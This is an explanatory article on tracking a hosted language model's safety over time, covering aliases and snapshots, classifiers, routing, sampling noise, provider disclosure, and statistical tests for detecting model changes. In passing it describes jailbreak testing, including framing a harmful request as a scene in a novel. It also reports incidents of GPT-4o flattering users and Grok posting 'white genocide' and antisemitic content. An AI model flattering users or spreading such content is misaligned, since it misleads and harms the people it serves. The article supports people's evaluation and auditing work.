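# Tracking AI safety over time when the model behind an API keeps changing

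## What does it mean to track a hosted model's safety, and what can change underneath?

Companies mostly offer the strongest large language models as hosted services, running the model on their own computers while outsiders send it text and get text back. Tracking the safety of such a model means sending it dangerous or borderline requests month after month and recording how often it complies. These records are the usual evidence for claims that AI systems are becoming harder to misuse, or more reluctant to help with ordinary work. But the provider can change the service between tests, and the testers often change their tests too.

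Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests to one model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a script submit text, a model name and some settings, and receive an answer. The team wraps each request in a jailbreak, a prompt built to get the model to do something its developer wants it to decline, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Some answers are refusals. For the rest, a judge decides whether the answer actually gives harmful help. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for "I can't help with that", or another language model. The share of attacks that the judge scores as successful is the attack success rate. The team counts 40 successes, or 20%. A year later it tests the same model name again, counts 24, or 12%, and reports that the model has become harder to jailbreak.

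Any of these could have produced the fall:

- The developer trained the model further, and it now resists attacks it used to fall for.
- The name now leads to a different model.
- The provider put a filter in front of the model, which is as pliable as ever behind it.
- The provider blocked these particular attacks, by now a year old, and fresh ones work as well as the old ones did.
- The team switched to a stricter judge, or allowed three attempts per request where it used to allow five.
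- The provider's misuse monitoring noticed the team's account and began to restrict it.
- The team had a lucky draw the first time, or an unlucky one the second.

Most readers will take the headline to mean the first of these. The same list, with the signs reversed, applies to a refusal rate, which is the share of requests the system declines. When the requests are harmless, this is called over-refusal.

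### What a model name points to

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions behind the alias `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a monthly test of that name would have measured several different models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) identifies ten documented releases in nineteen months under DeepSeek's model name `deepseek-chat`, based on the company's release notes.

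A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot although it has no date, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. Even a dated name can be redirected. In May 2025, Google announced that the "03-25" preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the "05-06" version. In a post on Google's forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported seeing the switch take effect in local tests and then apparently lapse.

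### The layers of a deployed system

People outside the company always query a deployed system, which combines the model with its system prompt, safety classifiers, routing and serving software. Pinning a model snapshot therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays the same.

A hosted model's bottom layer is its weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Further training changes them, and providers have a continuing reason to do it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists new jailbreaks among the reasons providers modify models. Quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour. It varies between hosts as well as over time. Abraham and Bucknall found Together AI serving OpenAI's open-weight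 model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while another host, Groq, served the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of whatever the user writes, and small edits to it can matter. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added to its coding tool, Claude Code, on 16 April 2026. One of the company's evaluations later showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop in coding quality, and the company withdrew it after four days. A prompt edit could also affect behavior other than coding. According to the same report, Anthropic lowered the default effort the model spends on reasoning before it answers from high to medium in March, then restored it in April. A tester who leaves such settings at their defaults inherits every change to them.

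Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and can block them. They can change a measured rate substantially even when the model stays the same. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, a less capable model answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it in August, which cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% across its products. Anyone charting over-refusal on biology questions would have recorded a large improvement in "Fable 5" that came entirely from the classifier.

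Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a ChatGPT router that moves conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that began in August 2025, when some requests to Sonnet 4 were sent to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so two people testing the model in the same hour could have had quite different experiences.

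Serving software does the arithmetic that turns weights and input into text. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a reworked inference stack made its GPT-5.2 model about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. Speed-ups of this kind sometimes change a model's answers. Another of Anthropic's 2025 faults came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next word, which occasionally returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of workload and model. The company's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.

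A chatbot and an API can also treat the same request differently, even under the same model name, because the product around the model differs. When a classifier flags a question to a Fable model in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model usually answers and the app displays a notice. Through the API, the switch happens only if the developer has configured it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Otherwise the API returns a refusal, which contains no text if the classifier fires before any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows this as a normal response with an empty answer and a machine-readable refusal code, so a judge that looks for apologetic phrases would find nothing to score. The same classifier decision can therefore count as an answer in the app and as a refusal in the API.

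Results can also depend on the account used for testing. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors API traffic for suspicious activity on models it rates as high-risk in cybersecurity, and can temporarily cut off access, returning an error code. A jailbreak study looks like suspicious activity to the provider. If the team's script records those errors as failed attacks, the attack success rate falls because the team's own testing triggered the block.

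All of these layers can change behind an alias while its name stays the same. Even for a snapshot, the provider's promise typically covers less than users assume. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but says in the same document that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable identifier starts to behave differently.

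A silent update is a change to a deployed system that alters its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Abraham and Bucknall use the term for changes at any layer. When they score providers, they count a change as disclosed only if the provider ties it to a named version and an effective date. The August retraining of the Fable 5 classifier changed the system under the same name, but it was not a silent update because Anthropic announced it. The 2025 routing fault was silent for several weeks before it became one of the better documented changes.

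### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if the deployed system does not change at all, the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

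The model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Raising the temperature $T$ makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token is always chosen. Under ordinary settings, a jailbreak therefore has some probability of working, and a single attempt is only one sample.

Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the randomness in a hosted model's output. Computers round intermediate results, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, whom Willison (2025) quotes, consider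 this the primary reason that nearly all hosted models give varying output, since batch size changes with other people's traffic. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

These differences are tiny but measurable. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply, which fluctuated around a stable average. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with the random seed fixed, divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. A rounding difference changes the text only where two tokens are almost tied. If that happens at the start of an answer, between a word that opens a refusal and one that opens a recipe, the rounding difference could also change the judge's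 verdict.

### Three terms and one number

The possible causes of the team's 8-point fall sort into a simple sum:

**observed change = change in the deployed system + change in the instrument + sampling error**

The instrument is everything the team measures with: its prompts, attacks, settings, number of attempts and judge. To make the sum exact, let $R(D,I)$ be the rate that instrument $I$ would give on deployed system $D$ if the team could repeat the test without end. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two measured rates, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the amounts by which chance pushed them off. Then

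$$r_2 - r_1 = [R(D_2,I_1) - R(D_1,I_1)] + [R(D_2,I_2) - R(D_2,I_1)] + (e_2 - e_1)$$

The first bracket is what the old test would have shown about the new system. The second is how changing the test affected the result.

The team can estimate the size of the last term statistically. If it drew a fresh 200 requests each year and tried each once, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from roughly 1 point to 15. With 2,000 requests a year, it would run from about 6 to 10. But no number of requests can separate the two brackets, because both are unknown and the two readings give only one equation. The team would see the same 8-point fall if the system improved by 8 points and the test stayed the same, if the system stayed the same and a stricter judge lowered the reading by 8, or if the system got 5 points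 worse while weaker attacks and a stricter judge together lowered the reading by 13.

The missing measurement is $R(D_2,I_1)$, the old test's result on the new system. A team can still obtain it if it kept its original prompts, attack code and judge. Otherwise, the team has to run the new test on the old system, which may no longer be available. OpenAI states on its *Deprecations* page that it regularly retires older models. The two routes may also split the change differently, since a new attack may work on the old system and fail on the new one. Even if a team keeps its files, the test may not stay constant. If the judge is itself a hosted model, it can change in all the ways described above, in addition to making the ordinary errors that judges make.

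### One snapshot, or today's service

"Is the model getting safer?" can be a question about one snapshot or about the service people are using now, and each needs its own series of measurements.

A snapshot series repeats the test on one pinned identifier for as long as the provider offers it. If the provider keeps its promise about the weights, results should stay roughly flat, and any real change points to the classifiers, the routing, the serving software or the instrument. Every such series eventually ends. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, though Abraham and Bucknall note that Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September. A current-service series tests whatever users get today, with all the filters on, and continues through every replacement of the model. Its results are supposed to change when any layer changes. A fall in its attack success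 rate is good news for the public even if a new filter caused the whole drop.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 showed how much a score can depend on whether a fallback model's answers count, though in tests of capability rather than safety. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, found that a less capable model, Opus 4.8, had taken over on about 8% of its tasks. Another evaluator, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the service with the fallback switched on and the second describes what a customer gets without it. Neither is a clean measurement of Fable 5's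 weights, which outsiders could reach only through the classifiers. When a classifier stops an attack and a weaker model answers it, a safety tester must likewise decide whether to count that answer.

So the team in the opening case needs to check whether its model name was an alias or a snapshot. If it was an alias, the 12% belongs to a current-service series and is evidence about the service, though possibly not about any one model. If it was a snapshot whose weights stayed fixed, the team can rule out the explanation most readers would reach for, that further training had taught the model to resist.

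## How much do providers disclose when a hosted model changes?

Providers publish release notes, retirement schedules and safety reports, which give dates for many changes that would otherwise look like unexplained jumps in test results over time. But they rarely say whether a published safety result applies to the system that answers API requests today, which is what testers most need to know.

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall released the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much providers document publicly. It covers nine companies that offer API access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that serve models from several developers. The main questionnaire has 29 questions, such as whether a changelog exists and whether the terms of service allow benchmarking. Four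 more questions apply only to hosts. One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
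| Terms of service that leave benchmarking unrestricted | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but the results can be hard to match to a model that outsiders can query. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the report doesn't state which tested system that snapshot corresponds to. A tester who measures a different refusal rate from the published one can't tell whether the model has changed or the report covered a different model. OpenAI will shut the snapshot down on 11 December 2026, after which outsiders can't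 retest it through the standard API.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 covers the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions that customers can't query, including versions without safeguards. A matching model name is also weak evidence that customers are using the tested snapshot. The provider's own software fills in the name returned with each API response, and no provider offers a public way to check the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it.

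The scorecard measures what providers disclose, not how often they make changes. A company could keep meticulous internal records and still score zero. Because there was only one rater, a different judgment on a borderline case could also change a count from two to three. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers looked for a counterexample before accepting each one.

A separate audit of a different sample reached the same result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reviewed documentation from seven developers and six hosts. None met its full standard, which requires a safety evaluation of a specific model version, an API identifier for the version being served, and a clear explanation of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation.

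The paper also reports four small experiments on live systems. They covered answers that redirect a user for safety reasons without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated testing under deterministic settings for 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four, and the missing documentation made it impossible to attribute the variation to a particular cause. A team that queries DeepSeek V3 through one host in January and another in June could therefore mistake a difference between hosts for a change over time.

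Good release notes help testers track these changes. DeepSeek served ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat`, but it named and dated each one, so a careful tester could split the series at each change. When it released V2.5, DeepSeek upgraded both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` to that model and kept both names so that existing software would keep working. Anyone who compared the "chat" and "coder" models after that date was comparing V2.5 with itself. Eight of the nine providers keep some kind of changelog, but according to Abraham and Bucknall, these cover launches and prices much more consistently than changes in an existing model's behaviour.

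### What a pinned name guarantees

Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights and configuration fixed, but not the serving infrastructure around it. Any updated version gets a new identifier.

Google's policy is looser. It says that a stable model name points to one specific model and that stable models "usually don't change". Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, Google announced in its changelog, with no earlier warning there, that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A monthly series that began under that name in August would have switched models by its November reading at the latest, with no error to show when. Google DeepMind's safety document, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), describes the model that the name originally pointed to.

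A request for a retired Claude model fails. That is worse for a business whose software stops working, but better for a time series, as long as the team's script doesn't record the error as a failed attack.

Even a published list of aliases can be ambiguous. In May 2026, Google Cloud's table of automatically updated aliases listed `gemini-2.5-pro` as both an alias and the stable version it pointed to. A tester using that name could not tell from the table whether they had pinned a version.

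OpenAI's compatibility policy, in a 2025 copy hosted by the software company Apidog, treats changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible. It advises developers to pin a version and run their own evaluations. The classification makes sense for ordinary software, because requests still go through and return answers, but safety testers are measuring the behaviour itself.

Testers are also losing control of sampling settings. Google deprecated temperature and two related controls in July 2026, and according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, its servers ignore them for that model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the same controls as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. An old script that sets temperature to zero will therefore fail on that version of Anthropic's API, while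 on Gemini 3.8 Flash it will run without an error but at a temperature the testers didn't choose.

### How long an old snapshot lasts

A team often needs access to the old and new models at the same time to separate a change in the model from a change in the test. Retirement policies limit how long both are available.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is half the minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI's schedule lists no safety or compliance reason. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's first-token probabilities for two weeks in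 2025, and outsiders may soon be unable to repeat that measurement. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that the model would retire on 22 January 2027. Anthropic tells users attached to older models that it has historically deprecated most of them about a year after release. It acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again, but for now outside testers can't use the preserved weights.

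Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it shuts down a preview model, but it announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down eleven days later, on 9 March. A developer pointed out the shortfall in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. The successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had come out on 19 February, so anyone could run the two models side by side for 18 days. After that, the old name pointed to the new model.

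A provider can also close a model to new customers before retiring it. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A team already tracking these models could continue its series of measurements, but a team without prior use could not run the same tests to check the results.

Another host may keep a model longer than its developer does. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Cohere withdrew `command-r-03-2024` from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock served it until August 2026. However, moving a series of measurements to another host can change the results. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can give a different refusal rate there.

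Providers change their chatbots on a different schedule from their APIs. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days after announcing the removal, and left the API unchanged. None of the seven scorecard providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. A team that tests chatbots through their websites can therefore record the product name and the date, but usually not the model version.

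### How past changes came to light

In the best-known cases, users noticed first and the explanation came later.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and Fortune (2026) later wrote that critics had found it "borderline sycophantic". OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In about four days, the same model name had referred to the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI later said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. It also had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy.

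In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, xAI blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours upstream of the language model. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders, who can now see edits as they appear. But they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't see changes to the rest of the system.

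Anthropic did not explain its serving faults of August 2025 until September. A similar episode followed in 2026, when users of Claude Code complained for six weeks before the company traced the problem to three changes. Two were the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to write less. The third, LeadDev reports, was a bug introduced on 26 March that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning during a session. It lasted until 10 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the API nor the model weights changed. A team testing the same models through the API would therefore not have detected the decline that Claude Code users correctly reported.

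Anthropic says its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes even with access to its own deployment logs, so an outsider who runs a monthly test has little chance of finding them without help.

Developers sometimes suspect that a model has changed but can't confirm it. In the forum thread *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a developer described sending Google's model batches of 33 short audio clips, with settings unchanged since April, and getting less consistent answers than before. The developer asked whether Google had swapped the model between 6 July and 6 August, and whether any model name always refers to the same version. The loss of consistency might have come from a new model,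 a change in how Google served it, or the particular clips, and the developer had no public record that would show which.

These cases probably overrepresent changes that are easy to notice, such as flattery, antisemitic posts and broken code. Users may not complain when a chatbot becomes slightly more willing to answer chemistry questions or a filter starts blocking last year's jailbreaks, even though changes like these matter most to a series that tracks jailbreaks and refusals.

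### Proposed remedies

The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short string computed from the deployment's contents that changes if the contents change. It also keeps older versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as the strongest form of version pinning in their sample, since a tester can record the hash and return to the identical version later. The tester still has to trust that the host is serving the version identified by the hash it reports. A hash of the model alone would also miss changes to a classifier or router outside it, but it would still have prevented the confusion over `gemini-3.7-flash`.

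For changes to the wider system, the same researchers propose disclosure rules with three triggers:

- **Capability:** a large enough shift on a benchmark, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability would require a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** a measurable shift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts would require the provider to update its documentation.
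- **Component:** a change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or similar parts would require a log entry within a set time.

The component rule would probably help testers most, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring an effect first. For instance, it would have given them the date of Claude Code's instruction to write less before anyone knew that the instruction hurt coding. It would help less with faults that a provider doesn't know it has introduced. Catching those requires the drift rule, which needs thresholds, and the researchers offer theirs only as illustrations. They also warn that a provider could keep a model's answers stable on the official prompts while its behaviour shifts on others. Rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use private ones would reduce that problem.

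Providers could deal with retirements by guaranteeing that the old and new snapshots will both be available under separate names for a fixed period after the new one is released. Notice periods alone don't guarantee this overlap, because a provider can give notice long before the replacement exists or route the old name to another model on the day of the announcement. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash overlapped for 36 days.

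Six of the nine providers in the scorecard also have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly bars use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. These broader clauses pose much less risk to an academic group measuring refusals than to a rival developer. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports.

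The researchers propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, work non-commercially and notify the provider within a set period. If a provider knows in advance which account belongs to a safety study, it could treat that account differently, and the results would no longer describe what ordinary customers get. Notifying the provider after data collection would avoid this. Even with a safe harbour, an automated misuse monitor might still block the account partway through the study.

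### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to keep their model documentation up to date. They must give relevant parts of it to businesses that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. The code encourages them to publish the documentation but doesn't require it. Developers of the most capable models must also give the AI Office a safety report and update it if a change seriously undermines its conclusions.

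None of this gives outside testers a dated public record of every change. Abraham and Bucknall also criticise current frameworks for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for when a modified model counts as substantially changed, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training. Rewriting a system prompt takes almost no computing power, so a provider could change a hosted model's refusals considerably without approaching the threshold.

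### Why providers may keep a change quiet

Some safeguard changes can't wait for a notice period. If a provider learns that a new jailbreak extracts weapons instructions, it should block the attack immediately, and few testers would want it to delay to keep their results comparable over time. OpenAI makes a similar exception for model retirements, promising only as much notice as is reasonably possible if safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown.

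Detailed announcements can also help attackers. If a provider announces that a classifier now catches requests disguised as laboratory homework, everyone learns that the disguise used to work, and it may still work on other companies' models. If it announces that a filter has become less strict on some topic, attackers learn where to try next. Providers also have more self-interested reasons for silence, since disclosure costs money, exposes them to audits and limits how freely they can adjust a product.

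Security is a strong reason not to publish the details of a fix straight away, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that something changed. An entry such as "safety classifier updated, 14 August, all API traffic" would give testers most of what they need for a time series. It gives them a date on which to look for a break, without revealing which attacks failed. Attackers might see the entry and try again, but they can already find out whether a jailbreak works by sending it. If only some customers get the change at first, the provider should say so in the entry, or testers will look for a clean break that isn't there.

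The provider could publish the details later, once the fix has spread and the old attack no longer works. Software companies often do roughly this with security flaws, fixing them first and publishing the technical account afterwards. A team tracking safety over time can tolerate the delay, because it can reinterpret its August measurement in November. But the team can't recover a measurement it failed to take, so the provider still needs to publish the short notice with the date promptly.

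If even the date of a change is sensitive, a provider could give the full record in confidence to a regulator or an approved auditor, who could check, for example, whether a claimed improvement coincided with a new filter. The public would have to rely on the regulator's or auditor's judgment, and a testing team without access to the record would still have to infer from the model's answers alone whether anything had changed.

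## Can an outsider detect that a hosted model has changed?

Outsiders can often tell from a model's answers that something about it has changed, but usually not what changed or whether it affects safety. For some models, a year of hourly checks for changes costs less than a dollar.

The simplest check would be an identifier that changes whenever the system does. OpenAI's older API returns a code called `system_fingerprint`, which the company says identifies the backend configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeatedly sending one prompt to six OpenAI model names. Even the steadiest, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. A tester who treated every new code as an update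 would have reported updates constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open-weight models could usually name their family or developer, but gave correct details about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Testers therefore have to compare the model's answers instead of relying on its description of itself.

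### The two-sample test

Suppose a tester sends the same prompts to a model in January and again in June. Let $P$ be the probability distribution that the January system draws its answers from, and $Q$ the distribution for June. The tester wants to know whether $P = Q$. The two batches of answers will differ even if nothing has changed, because the model samples its words partly at random, so the tester has to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

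A permutation test checks whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance, and it makes very few assumptions. The tester first measures how far apart the batches are. A script then shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two random piles of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the piles in the same way. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If it is below a chosen threshold, often 5%, the tester concludes that the system changed.

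The threshold sets how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The test's power is its chance of catching a real change, which depends on the size of the change, the number of answers and the measure of distance. The best measure depends on how much the API reveals.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only the text of the answers. Their main version has 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt, up to 50 tokens long. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If $k(y,y')$ is that count, the distance between the batches is

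$$\text{MMD} = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2E[k(p,q)]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are two January answers and $q$ and $q'$ are two June answers. The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each month, and the last measures how alike they are across months. If the system hasn't changed, a January answer resembles a June answer as closely as it resembles another January answer, and the terms cancel. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

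The researchers tried the test on five open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices), and its median power was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages. Training on one subject tends to shift a model's answers on others, so extra training on refusals would probably be detectable with Wikipedia prompts too.

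In summer 2024 the researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) with the weights Meta had published for its Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A tester who keeps an endpoint's earlier answers can use the same method to compare them with its later ones.

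### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities for the most likely candidates along with each token. If a reply starts with "Hello", the log probabilities show how likely "Hello" was and what the alternatives were, which the text alone doesn't show. Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities in a test with a one-letter prompt, "x", and one token of output.

The numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers send the prompt $N$ times in each period and average the results. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists. The test statistic is

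$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If a token is missing from one response's list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Here is a small example with invented numbers, with three requests in each month and two candidate tokens:

| | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| January | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 |
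| January average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| June | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.85, −0.90, −0.95 |
| June average | −0.70 | −0.90 |

The averages moved by 0.20 and 0.30, so $S = 0.25$. Six responses can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. The real split and its mirror image both give 0.25, and the other 18 give less than 0.11, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The shift is easy to see, but 0.10 is the lowest p-value possible with three requests per group. With ten per group, there are 184,756 splits, and the same shift could give a p-value of about 0.00001.

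The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to see how small a change the method could detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in all, by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher number to a real change than to a comparison of the original model with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

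| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The top two intervals overlap a good deal, so the benchmark doesn't show which of those methods is more accurate, but their costs differ by a factor of more than two thousand. An earlier monitoring project, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

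Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, while Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be deleted. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes much smaller changes to the model.

### Methods that need only text

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also restrict access later, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025, when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests to those models there.

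Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get around this by running their own copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they collect one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. They score each answer by finding where each of its tokens ranks in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, then averaging the logs of those ranks. Finally, they rank the API's answer among the 100 local ones by score, breaking ties at random.

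If the two models are the same, the API's answer to each prompt is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, measures how far they depart from an even spread. If the ranks cluster at one end, the provider is serving a different model.

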